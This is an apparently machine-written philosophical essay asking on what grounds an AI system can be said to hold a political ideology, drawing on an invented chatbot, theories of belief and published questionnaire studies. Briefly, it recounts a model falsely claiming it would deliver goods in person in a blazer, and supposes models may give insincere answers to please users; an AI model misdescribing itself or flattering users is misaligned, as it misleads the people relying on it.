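# On What Grounds Can an AI System Be Said to Hold an Ideology?

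## What it could mean for an AI system to hold an ideology

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots built on such models now answer political questions for many people, and politicians, journalists and researchers describe them as left-wing, "woke", conservative or faithful to a party line. In its plainest sense, an ideology is a coherent set of political beliefs and values, and normally people, parties and movements have one. Whether software can have one too depends partly on what would make the description true. People point to the model's answers, the material it was trained on, the aims of the developer that trained it, the aims of the deployer that offers it to users, or the political causes its revenue funds. Each of these is a *ground*, a kind of fact offered as the reason for ascribing an ideology to an AI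 system.

An AI system can be said to hold different ideologies on different grounds, as an invented system called Tern shows. A developer trained Tern on a large sample of the web in which secular and liberal writers outnumber conservative ones, then tuned it, with only partial success, to treat political questions neutrally. A campaign group allied with a right-wing party now runs Tern on its website, with hidden instructions to argue the party's case on tax and immigration, and Tern's answers follow them. On subjects the instructions don't cover, such as abortion and gun control, its answers lean mildly left. The group pays a monthly fee to the developer's parent company, whose founders are large donors to the left-wing party that the group exists to defeat.

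| Ground | The relevant fact about Tern | The ideology it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Right-wing answers on two subjects, mildly left-wing ones elsewhere | Depends on the question |
| Lineage | Web text by many hands, mostly secular and liberal | Diffusely liberal |
| Developer | Tuning for neutrality | None |
| Deployer | Instructions to argue one party's case | The right-wing party's |
| Revenue | Fees that enrich donors to the other party | The left-wing party's |

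Two critics can agree on every fact in the table, yet one may call Tern right-wing because of its instructions and the other left-wing because of its owners.

### Where each ground attaches

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they run an enormous quantity of text through the model and gradually adjust its internal numbers so that it predicts each next piece of text better. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that the users of Reddit, a common source of this text, are far from representative of the wider population, so a model learns from a skewed mixture of values rather than a single perspective. The lineage ground applies to pretraining and to any earlier model from which the developer built the new one.

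Next, in post-training, the developer trains the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its own attempts, until it behaves like an assistant. The developer also chooses the pretraining text, but it decides how the model should handle a question about abortion most directly in post-training, so the developer ground applies mainly here. Researchers disagree about how deep the changes go. Trhlik and colleagues read earlier research as showing that post-training mostly changes style and format and leaves the values absorbed in pretraining largely intact. If so, Tern's leftward lean on gun control is roughly what we would expect.

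The deployer, which may or may not be the developer, then makes the model available to users. It usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and that users rarely see. The system prompt does not change the model's internal numbers, and the deployer can replace it in a minute. The deployer ground rests on this prompt and the purpose behind it. The output ground applies to the resulting text, which pretraining, post-training, the system prompt and the user's wording all help to shape. The revenue ground falls outside this sequence because it concerns what happens to the money afterwards. In Tern's case, the money did not influence any answer.

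### The grounds in current disputes

On 1 December 2026 the US vice president, JD Vance, accused the creators of nearly every major AI model of holding secular, progressive views and building them into the model's responses, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, replied that Vance had made a possible exception for "the one guy who's been caught doing it", meaning Elon Musk. They disagree about which developers are to blame, but both attribute a model's ideology to its developer.

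The output ground requires no view about anyone's motives. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported a Washington Post test that put researchers' questions on contested political issues to the models behind several chatbots. ChatGPT's model gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer and only right-leaning ones once. Google's Gemini offered both sides more than 90 per cent of the time. Models marketed as conservative, including Musk's Grok, still cited left-leaning arguments more often on average. This is awkward for both Vance and Molloy because it suggests that a model's answers can differ from what its developer wanted, although marketing is a rough guide to what a developer attempted in training. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares the votes that models generate with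 the recorded votes of parties in parliaments. It also finds left-leaning or centrist tendencies, along with a negative bias towards right-conservative parties.

ChatGPT provides a real-world parallel to Tern. Greg Brockman, the president of its developer OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports President Trump, and another $25 million to Leading the Future, a committee that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry. InternetUA (2026), in *Дружина співзасновника OpenAI стала одним із найбільших спонсорів Республіканської партії*, gives these figures, citing Vanity Fair. The couple had promised Leading the Future $50 million, but Brockman withdrew the rest after an intense backlash, according to Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. So a model whose answers lean left, by the Post's count,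 earns money for a company whose president has funded a pro-Trump committee. The gifts came from the couple and not from OpenAI, so the link between a subscriber's fee and a campaign is less direct. *Bleeding the Future*, a page by QuitGPT, which organises a boycott of ChatGPT, ignores these distinctions and names "ChatGPT & Palantir" as the builders of Leading the Future, as if ChatGPT itself were a donor.

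Official rules can mix grounds too. A US executive order of July 2025 requires language models that the federal government buys to be ideologically neutral, and Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies how to apply it. The neutrality principle has one requirement about output and one about intention. Models must be nonpartisan tools that do not slant responses towards "ideological dogmas", and developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgements into the output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. If an agency bought Tern with the campaign group's prompt still in place, Tern would fail the first requirement, but its developer, having aimed at neutrality, would arguably meet the second. Vought seems aware that responsibility can lie elsewhere, since agencies may also ask vendors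 about pretraining, system prompts, training done abroad and changes made by a vendor that is not the developer, though they need not ask who profits.

### Senses of "ideology"

Some of this confusion is older than computing. Antoine Destutt de Tracy, usually credited with coining "ideology", used it to mean a science of ideas, and Napoleon soon turned the name of Destutt de Tracy's circle into a term of abuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025), the word's present uses probably have no conceptual unity, though nearly all concern partiality, partisanship or both.

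The main division is between a descriptive and a critical sense of "ideology". In the descriptive sense, naming someone's ideology neither praises nor blames them. The philosopher Raymond Geuss, in a 1981 text reprinted in Eagleton's *Ideology* (1994), starts from a version so broad that every human group has an ideology, simply because its members have beliefs, attitudes and rituals. By that standard, almost any model with any regularity in its answers would have one too. Geuss also describes a narrower version, ideology as world-view, whose elements are systematically connected, hard to give up and influential over a wide range of conduct. The critical sense adds an accusation, usually that an ideology props up an unjust social order. Philosophers most often use the word in this sense, according to *Theories of Ideology* (Buchanan and Levinson, 2025). The observation that Tern argues for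 lower taxes supports a descriptive claim at most. The title of the 2025 executive order uses "woke" as a criticism, and anyone who makes that criticism needs to explain what is wrong with the pattern as well as show that it exists.

For the descriptive sense, the political scientist Philip Converse gave a definition that researchers can measure. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964), he preferred the term "belief system" because he found "ideology" too muddled. A belief system is a set of ideas and attitudes tied together by *constraint*, which means that we can predict some of a person's positions from others and, in what Converse called the dynamic case, that a change in one position brings changes elsewhere. In his example, someone who opposes expanding Social Security probably also opposes nationalising industry and steeply progressive taxes. Constraint comes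 in degrees, and Tern shows little of it, because its position on tax poorly predicts its position on guns. A system that slants nearly every answer may therefore still lack an ideology.

Converse thought that political ideas are tied together more by society than by logic. The Shakers withdrew from the secular world much as the Amish did, yet they prized labour-saving inventions and built a prototype of the washing machine. Most people take in opinions as packages, and learn which ideas go together without learning why. These packages are the sort of regularity that a language model would learn from predicting text, and a model might reproduce one faithfully without grasping the reasons behind it. But on Converse's account much of the public doesn't grasp the reasons either, so a poor grasp of reasons cannot by itself show that a model has no belief system.

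Theorists also disagree about where ideology is found. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes some as cognitivists, who locate it in beliefs and other mental representations, though many of them accept that the beliefs may be implicit in how people talk and behave. Culturalists locate it in habits, practices and the shared scripts people draw on when they act. For a cognitivist, Tern has an ideology only if it has beliefs, or something close enough to them. A culturalist can treat Tern as part of an ideology, like a hymn or a school textbook, without deciding whether it has beliefs. But a hymn does not *hold* an ideology, and if Tern is ideological only in that way, the ideology belongs to the people and practices around it, and "Tern is conservative" is shorthand for a fact about them.

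Anyone who accuses an AI system of holding an ideology in the critical sense must also say what is wrong with that ideology. Geuss distinguishes three kinds of criticism, which roughly match three of the grounds.

- Epistemic criticism finds fault with the beliefs themselves, for instance because they present value judgements as facts or one group's interest as everybody's. Complaints about a model's output are mostly of this kind.
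- Functional criticism finds fault with what the beliefs do, typically that they stabilise or legitimise domination. Revenue complaints come closest to it, with a difference: Geuss has in mind the effects of people accepting certain ideas, whereas Tern's fees reach the left-wing party whether or not anyone believes a word of its answers.
- Genetic criticism finds fault with where the beliefs came from, including the motives for adopting them. Lineage complaints belong here, and so do many complaints about developers.

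A well-known objection to genetic criticism is that it commits the genetic fallacy, since how a belief arose does not settle whether it is true. Geuss allows that a disreputable origin is a reason to examine a belief more carefully, but not in itself a reason to reject it. He suggests limiting the criticism to beliefs that people hold from motives they could not acknowledge without seeing that they had no reason to hold them. It is hard to say what would correspond to such a motive in a language model. Buchanan and Levinson instead place the epistemic fault in the processes by which beliefs form and spread. On their version, a complaint about skewed training data could count as epistemic, and it would be less open to the objection, since a bad sample is a reason to distrust what someone learned from it.

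### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about AI and politics often conflate four claims: that a model produces slanted text, that it has a stable political disposition, that it holds political values, and that it serves a political interest. These claims need different evidence, and proving one does not prove the next.

Slanted text is the easiest to show, since a single answer is enough and any capable model will write a party speech when asked. A disposition is a tendency that persists across many prompts and settings, and the evidence that models have such tendencies is mixed. Trhlik and colleagues had five models make over 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, some with no surrounding task and others while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. When the models compared 15 countries on traits such as how democratic they are or how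 good their "vibes" are, about 77 per cent of the country-and-trait combinations shifted significantly between at least two of the settings. In a companion experiment on 50 possible outcomes, the broad ordering stayed the same, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. Preferences among countries are not party politics, but the result suggests that one kind of prompt is not enough to establish a fixed disposition. *POW* (2025) adds that a model's default position is a poor guide to the range of positions it is willing to express, and two models with the same default could differ widely in what they refuse to argue.

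Holding a value seems to take more than a steady tendency. A thermostat has a steady tendency to keep a room at a set temperature, but we don't think it values that temperature. What else it takes to hold a value, and whether a language model could have it, are questions for the philosophy of mind.

A system can serve a political interest without meeting any of the other three descriptions. Even a perfectly neutral Tern would send money to its owners' party. McCarney (1980), in *The Real World of Ideology*, finds a similar separation in Marx, whom he reads as calling ideas ideological because they serve a class interest, not because that interest produced them. Jon Elster, in another chapter of Eagleton's anthology, warns against the opposite inference, since beliefs that arise from a group's social position need not benefit that group. Engels traced the Calvinist doctrine of predestination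 to the merchant's helplessness before the market, but it is hard to see what merchants gained from believing they were helpless. By the same reasoning, a model that picked up its developers' outlook need not serve their interests.

### Two tests for a ground

A ground is *coherent* if it identifies a property of the system and leads to one verdict about it. If Tern's owners switched their donations to the right-wing party, the revenue ground would lead to the opposite verdict, even though every number inside Tern stayed the same. This alone does not rule the ground out, because some real properties depend on a thing's surroundings, as a banknote's value does. But anyone who relies on revenue has to explain why the property belongs to the model and not to its owners.

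Requiring a single verdict on a model's ideology is a problem even for the output ground. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the same ideological questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. When the language changed from English, four or five of the ten pairwise rankings of the models reversed, depending on the language and the ideological axis. Some reversals were between models with close scores, so the count somewhat overstates the inconsistency. Still, "model A is to the left of model B" may be true or false only relative to a language. A defender of the output ground can instead say that A is to the left of B in English, which is coherent but much narrower than what most people mean.

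A ground is *testable* if its defender can name an observation that would defeat it. One charge is that chatbots lean left because their makers do. If a developer tried to build a model with the opposite lean and it still leaned left, that would count against the charge. Schaul's result for Grok may be such a case, if the marketing reflects what happened in training. Someone could reply that the engineers must have been progressives even if the company wanted a different result, but that can also be tested by asking the engineers or looking at what they did. If no survey or training record would change the accuser's mind, the lean is the only evidence left for the motive, and the charge no longer explains the lean.

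## What philosophers require before a system counts as holding a value

Philosophers have written a great deal about whether language models have beliefs and desires, and much less about whether they have political values. But answering the first question would help considerably with the second. Someone who favours redistribution, for example, wants wealth to be spread more evenly and believes that measures such as taxes or transfers would achieve this. Any theory of desire and belief therefore supplies a condition for holding this value, and we can ask whether a model meets it. Most of these theories do not require consciousness, so a model might hold a value without feeling anything about it.

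### Values as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) judge such explanations by their accuracy, power and tractability. A powerful explanation makes predictions in many circumstances that we can specify independently, and a tractable one makes those predictions easy to work out. "The apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground" is tractable but has no power, since we can tell that the apple has the desire only from its falling. "She bought coffee because she wanted some" is much more powerful, because it also lets us predict that she will stop after a few cups and may want another tomorrow.

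Suppose a model endorses a wealth tax when a user asks about one. The hypothesis that it favours redistribution predicts this answer, but if the user sounded keen, so does the hypothesis that it agrees with whoever is asking. We can tell the two hypotheses apart when the user is a landlord complaining about tax, or when the task doesn't mention tax, such as dividing repair money between schools in rich and poor neighbourhoods. If the model keeps favouring the poorer side, the first hypothesis predicts behaviour that the second does not. For an interpretationist, this predictive success settles whether the model has the value.

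On this view, whether a system holds a value depends on what best explains its behaviour, not on what anyone believes explains it. Lederman and Mahowald imagine ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooling someone for an hour. That person might be sure that beliefs and desires best explain the conversation, but would be wrong, because treating ELIZA as a lookup table predicts more of its behaviour, including its mistakes. Similarly, a user who finds it natural to call a model "woke" could be wrong about what explains its answers.

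Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists already have a case for ascribing beliefs to language models. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask what else is true of Lu, it may answer that Lu teaches, holds office hours and reads French. In principle, the model's training and internal numbers fully explain that answer, but nobody can use them to predict the next one. We can predict it easily if we assume the model believes what we told it about Lu. Some inconsistency is compatible with having the belief, since people also misspeak and misremember. But if the model contradicted itself wildly about Lu, ascribing the belief would no longer help us predict its answers, and interpretationists would stop doing so. So a model could have beliefs about historians but no view on redistribution, if its answers about redistribution were erratic enough.

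### Inner states and dispositions to act

Other philosophers want more than a good fit with behaviour. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske require an internal state that represents what the system believes or wants and plays the right part in producing its behaviour. In our example, something inside the network would have to represent a more equal spread of wealth and influence the model's choices in favour of it. Dispositional accounts focus on the tendency to act. On Robert Stalnaker's version, people who desire something tend to act in ways that would help achieve it if their beliefs were true.

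Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examine both halves of this picture in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* and are much more confident about the first. They collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. A system's internal states must carry information about the world, help to cause what the system does, and combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. These states must also mirror the structure of what they represent and have arisen through a selection process, which for a model is training. They argue that language models meet all five conditions. In one of their main examples, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. From the model's internal activity, the researchers could work out whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they edited that activity, the model's predicted moves changed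 to suit the edited board.

A model's representation of redistribution doesn't show that the model supports it, since the model would also need that representation to argue against it. Even Tern, the campaign group's chatbot, presumably has one. A supporter would differ from an opponent in how it is disposed to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for such dispositions suggestive but inconclusive.

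Most models can only produce text, but Goldstein and Levinstein do not think this rules out desires, since a person who could act only by writing would still have them. They also point to models that work as software agents, which break a large task into parts, test their code and revise the plan when it fails. It is natural to describe such an agent as wanting to finish the job. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more as proposer if it had already played the responder, while ChatGPT-4's offer stayed the same. They take results like these as signs that models can reason strategically. The ChatGPT-3 result is weak evidence of a *distributive* value, though, because a settled view about fair shares should not depend much on which role the model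 has just played.

However, an agent's goals usually come from the user's prompt, and each session usually starts with no memory of earlier ones, though some products have memory features. Goldstein and Levinstein also worry that a model's behaviour may come from a mix of pretraining, later training, system prompts and user requests, with no clear order of priority among them. Similarly, a barrister has desires, but her client sets her goals in court, and we would not infer from her speech there that she shares the client's politics.

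They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have desires. Small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to see its outputs as serving a single goal. One possible reply is that each session contains a different agent with its own desires. Another is that a deeper goal, such as pleasing the user, stays fixed while the answers vary, so some of the answers are insincere. This second reply may rescue the claim that models have desires, but it doesn't support the claim that those desires are political. If a model supports redistribution to please one user and opposes it to please another, its stable desire is to please users and has nothing to do with redistribution.

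Instability is also a problem for representationalists, since a state that guides behaviour under one wording and not another hardly counts as a belief. But Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier to settle on the representationalist view, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

### Role-play, make-believe and meaningless text

In 2023 Murray Shanahan and two co-authors proposed that we think of a chatbot as playing a character, which lets us use words like "believes" and "wants" to describe the character without taking them literally. Shevlin (2026), in *Three Frameworks for AI Mentality*, notes that they were careful not to say what underlies the performance, and builds a stronger position from their idea, on which the mental states are never real. One piece of evidence for this position comes from Anthropic, an AI company that had a copy of its model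 Claude run a vending business in its offices. The model wrote that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, though it had no body or clothes. On the stronger position, "I think the rich should pay more" likewise fits the helpful, educated character the developer has chosen, rather than expressing a conviction, and a request to play a libertarian would produce different statements.

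Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, applies Kendall Walton's account of fiction to chatbots. In a game of make-believe, props determine what the players are to imagine. A doll makes it appropriate to imagine a baby, whatever its manufacturer intended. Mallory argues that a chatbot's text is also a prop, and that the user imagines a speaker who means it. The text is therefore literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful. On this view, ELIZA was a program, and DOCTOR, the therapist it played, was a fictional character. ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, thought his secretary was deluded when she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than someone who cries at a play.

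If Mallory is right, "Tern opposes redistribution" is correct only within a fiction, like "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street", and ascribes nothing to the software. The sentence can still be informative, because we can study a character to learn about what generates it, as a historian might read an old novel to learn about the prejudices of its period. A slanted character would then be evidence about a model's training text, but not evidence that the model holds any values.

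Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further. They argue that words get their meaning on an occasion from the speaker's intentions, and that language models cannot have intentions of the right kind. To support the first premise, they imagine a woman who says that a bat is stuck in the window. She may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and only her intention settles which, even if everyone around her takes her to mean the other. Political language has similar ambiguities. For example, "a liberal view of taxation" suggests higher taxes to many Americans and lower ones to many Europeans. Hattangadi and Schoubye extend the point to unambiguous words. They argue that people could interpret any string of marks in endless ways, and that it takes a speaker's beliefs and intentions to tie a word to one community's conventions.

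They base the second premise on how models process text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are often meaningless fragments, and gives each one a number. According to Hattangadi and Schoubye, "bat" is encoded the same way whether it means the animal or the cricket bat. Training then rewards the model for predicting tokens, so if it has any implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens tend to follow which. If both premises hold, a model that produces "the state should tax wealth" has not made a political statement and cannot have expressed a value by it. Hattangadi and Schoubye accept that readers can still form true beliefs from such text.

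### Replies to the sceptics

The step about encoding looks like the weakest part of the case for meaninglessness. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, a token's starting code is the same everywhere, but each layer of the network then changes it based on the words before it. By the later layers, "bat" after a mention of cricket need not have the same code as "bat" after a mention of caves. Hattangadi and Schoubye could instead rely on their more general claim that any set of codes allows endless interpretations. But one could say the same of patterns of firing in a brain, so they would need to explain why the problem doesn't apply to brains.

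Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen dispute the premise about intentions instead. A student who has read only one false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him, because she got the name from people who use it for him. A model gets its words from people too. Hattangadi and Schoubye answer, following Saul Kripke, that borrowing a name requires at least the intention to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate this point and think a very slight intention would be enough, roughly an intention to take part in a linguistic community. They see no clear argument that models cannot have it. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that speakers often need a more specific intention as well, for instance to determine whether "bat" means the animal or the piece of sports equipment.

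Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model's new sentences can inherit meaning from human writing even if the model has no intentions, much as a photocopy of a biography is about its subject although the copier intends nothing. If so, a model could produce meaningful, slanted text without holding any values, as a photocopier does when it copies a manifesto. But they also describe a case that is hard to explain this way. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure and describe the person under an invented name, and it wrote about "Marion Starlight", a French revolutionary who was plainly Robespierre. No earlier text used that name for him. Philosophers usually explain a new name's reference by the intention of the person who introduces it, so Lederman and Mahowald count the case as some evidence that models have intentions.

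In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) criticise the more general sceptical arguments. One common argument is that models lack some mental capacity because they fail on slight variations of a task. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure may have a shallower cause. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens and not as letters, which is closer to bad eyesight than to bad reasoning. People make odd mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer without noticing that the ark was Noah's. The same caution applies to values. A voter who says she supports redistribution but balks at taxing the family home may still value redistribution. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a pervasive pattern of failures would be stronger evidence that the capacity or value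 is missing.

Grzankowski and colleagues point out that the common argument that a model is "just" predicting the next token, or just multiplying matrices, rules out a mental explanation only if it offers an explanation that competes with the mental one and is better. Often neither is true. The firing of neurons explains human behaviour without showing that people lack beliefs, and matrix multiplication would explain any output, so it doesn't help us predict a particular one. The objection that a model supports redistribution only because its training text did has the same flaw, since a left-wing upbringing may explain someone's left-wing views without showing that she lacks them.

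Human writing is full of people reporting their thoughts and feelings, so a model trained on it would produce such reports whether or not they were true. Grzankowski and colleagues grant this for reports of conscious experience, and Shevlin, one of the co-authors, makes the same point about models' descriptions of their mental states in general. A model's statement that it supports redistribution is therefore weaker evidence that it holds that value than how it divides a budget.

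Shevlin's survey describes three frameworks, which treat models as mindless machines, mere role-players, or minimal cognitive agents with a few simple mental states. He favours exploring the third. His main objection to pure role-play is that it doesn't account for whatever is playing the role. An actor's real intentions explain why a character sounds angry, but if nothing in a chatbot has intentions, the consistency of its character needs another explanation. One possible explanation is that coherent work can arise without an author. In the Surrealist game "exquisite corpse", each player adds to a story or drawing after seeing only a fragment of it, and the result usually makes some sense. Shevlin thinks this comparison fits models fresh from pretraining, which drift between voices, but fits current assistants less well, because they keep a steady persona while taking in new information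 and cooperating with other agents.

This is a good reply to the claim that models have no mental states, but a weaker one to the claim that they have no political values. The player behind a role needs goals, but these may only be goals like playing the part well, as when a conservative actor plays Lenin. So even if Shevlin is right about minimal agency, a model's support for redistribution could belong entirely to the role.

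Shevlin's account of belief helps to make the remaining question less all-or-nothing. He calls mental concepts such as nausea deep because they are tied to particular bodily mechanisms. Belief is comparatively shallow, since we ascribe it mostly from long-run behaviour. If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against factory farms, we say she believes eating meat is wrong, although we would take it back if we learned she was only trying to impress someone. Shevlin also suggests that states can be more or less belief-like along several dimensions, including how they respond to evidence, how freely they combine with other beliefs and how much emotion they carry. Political beliefs are an awkward case for models, because in people they are typically deeply held, emotional and tied to identity. A model's stance on redistribution might guide its reasoning as a belief does, yet the model might lose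 nothing by abandoning it.

### Weights, persona or conversation

In the claim "The model favours redistribution", "the model" could mean the weights, which are the numbers that training produces. It could also mean the default persona, the character users meet when nobody has asked for a different one, or a single conversation, as in the proposal that each session contains its own agent.

Suppose Tern's developer also licenses the same weights to a trade union, and only the system prompt differs between deployments. The campaign group instructs the chatbot to oppose a wealth tax, and the union instructs it to support one. With no system prompt, the chatbot mildly supports the tax.

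| Bearer | Behaviour to explain | Does it favour redistribution? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Argues for whichever side the deployer picks, and leans left otherwise | No settled view, or a weak one that instructions override |
| The default persona | Mildly supports the tax | Yes, mildly |
| A conversation on the campaign group's site | Opposes the tax throughout | No |
| A conversation on the union's site | Supports the tax throughout | Yes |

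Two critics who disagree about Tern may simply be talking about different rows.

The theories differ on what would hold the value. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about representation primarily concern the underlying model, while questions about action concern the chatbot built on it. They also discuss Grace Helton's view that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it in response to strong evidence. Arguments don't change a model's weights while it is in use, but within a conversation the model can take in a new fact and change its answer. By Helton's standard, a conversation is therefore a better candidate for a believer than the weights. Mallory's characters are different again because they can persist when the software is replaced. Siri remained Siri when Apple replaced the programs underneath, so a persona might keep its name through a complete change of weights,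 with or without keeping its politics.

If the conversation is what holds a value, a one-line instruction creates the value and closing the window destroys it. That may be enough for a desire, but an ideology in Raymond Geuss's sense of a world-view is supposed to be hard to give up. If the weights are what holds it, values become hard to attribute, because weights that can produce a convincing socialist and a convincing libertarian will seldom have a simple politics of their own. People who call ChatGPT left-wing usually mean something like the default persona, which they expect to find again tomorrow. That seems the best reading of the public claim, as long as nobody applies the verdict to a deployed product with a political system prompt.

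### Understanding an ideology without holding it

A model can understand an ideology very well without holding it in any of these senses. In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały tested only this understanding. They described a world of sentient flat shapes in which shapes with fewer angles can join the Highest Council more easily, and no shape chooses how many angles it has. They then asked seven models what would make this world just according to John Rawls and, separately, according to Robert Nozick. Rawls allows inequalities only where there is fair equality of opportunity and where they most benefit the worst off. Nozick accepts any degree of inequality, as long as people acquired and exchanged what they have without violating anyone's rights. The world of shapes was new as far as Asghari and Biały could tell, so a model could not answer well just by recalling a textbook.

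They graded the answers as they would grade student essays, against their own reading of the two philosophers. All seven models recalled Rawls's ideas correctly, and five applied them properly to the shapes. Four did so for Nozick. The smallest Llama model credited Nozick with a principle associated with Rawls, and a small Qwen model confused the two theories. Only QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, also reflected on its own answers. For Rawls, it suggested that a council dominated by triangles and squares might be acceptable if its policies improved life for pentagons and hexagons. For Nozick, it concluded that the system is just if the shapes acquired their angles justly and the council protects everyone's rights. The models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the failures are weak evidence of current models' abilities.

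QwQ-32B produced a good case for helping the worst off when the prompt named Rawls, and a good case for leaving inequality alone when it named Nozick. If applying a theory well were enough for holding it, the model would be both a Rawlsian and a Nozickian. Asghari and Biały say they are not trying to classify the models' own ideologies. Conversely, a voter can sincerely favour redistribution without being able to state any theory of justice that supports it.

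Asghari and Biały draw on a tradition that treats an ideology as a map of linked concepts that people use to find their way around the social world. On that view, holding an ideology means relying on the map, while understanding it only requires having the map. In their experiment, the prompt named a philosopher, which determined the map the model used. A test for holding could leave out the name, ask what would make the experiment's world of shapes just, and see which map the model uses. It would also need to check whether the model uses the same map for hospital waiting lists and inheritance law.

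### What each account tells an experimenter to measure

Each account points to a different experiment, and to a different result that would count against the claim that a model favours redistribution.

| Account | What to measure | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationist | Whether the value predicts behaviour on varied tasks better than rivals such as "agrees with the user" | A rival predicts as well or better and is as easy to use |
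| Dispositional | What the model does when it controls a budget or a plan, under many wordings | Its choices change with the wording, or it favours the poor only when someone asks about fairness |
| Representational | Whether editing an internal state that stands for redistribution changes the model's choices | The state tracks the topic, but editing it leaves the choices as they were |
| Role-play | Whether the lean survives a change of character | The lean changes with the part |
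| Meaning requires intention | Whether internal states separate the senses of a word like "liberal" and guide its use | The model's states do not separate the senses, or have no effect on its choice of words |

The table has no row for fictionalism because none of these results alone would show that a system literally holds the values its fictional character expresses. Mallory limits the theory to existing chatbots and allows that later systems might have real intentions. The theory is therefore open to evidence, but that evidence would have to concern intentions in general, and a consistent record on tax would not be enough.

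An experimenter should vary different things depending on whether the value is attributed to a conversation, the default persona or the weights. Testing a conversation means rewording questions and raising new subjects within the same session. Testing the default persona means opening many fresh sessions with no political instructions. A claim about the weights needs the widest range of tests, with system prompts from deployers across the political spectrum, because a lean that disappears when the system prompt changes is at best a weak property of the weights.

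## Evidence from political questionnaires

The most common way to find out where a model's default persona leans is to give it a political test written for people. The best known is the Political Compass Test, a free online quiz of 62 statements. Respondents answer each one with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website turns the answers into two scores between −10 and +10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian, and plots them as a point on a graph.

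The scoring formula is secret, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They submitted 372 sets of random answers to the website and fitted a formula to most of the scores. On the 50 sets they held back, the formula's predictions were typically off by about 0.003 points. It has 18 statements that affect only the economic score, 43 that affect only the social score, and one, about restricting monopolies, that affects neither. Going from one extreme answer to the other moves the score by 1.11 points on average for an economic statement and 0.47 for a social one.

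For example, a questionnaire might include the statement that globalisation should serve people rather than corporations. The table below shows the points for each answer, which are invented but typical in size for an economic statement. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so Debevc and colleagues multiply each answer's points by its probability.

| Answer | Points | Probability | Contribution |
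|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | −0.6 | 60% | −0.36 |
| Agree | −0.2 | 30% | −0.06 |
| Disagree | +0.2 | 10% | +0.02 |
| Strongly disagree | +0.6 | 0% | 0 |

The statement moves this model's economic score 0.40 points to the left. If a researcher recorded only the model's most likely answer, the score would move 0.6 points. The score is the sum over all 18 economic statements, so a model that leaned 0.40 points left on every one would score −7.2.

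### The early finding and the first objection

In 2023 Hartmann and colleagues described ChatGPT as left-libertarian, and other researchers soon reported a similar lean in other models. Röttger and colleagues objected in 2024 that the result depended on how researchers asked the questions. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports that Röttger and colleagues found models' answers flipped when they had to pick from the test's four options, and changed again after small paraphrases or when the models could answer freely.

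Kamal and colleagues then checked which features of the procedure affect the results. They gave the test to four small open models, using ten instruction wordings from Röttger's study and eight combinations of the settings that control how a model picks its words. The wording had a strong effect, most clearly on the economic score, while the settings made little difference.

### How far the scores move

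Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, seem to have found the opposite. They gave 26 models the Political Compass Test and two similar quizzes, ten times each, and 25 of the 26 landed in the left-libertarian quadrant. They also tried ten wordings, again adapted from Röttger's study, on seven models. Differences between models accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation in economic scores on the Political Compass Test, and wording for about 0.5 per cent.

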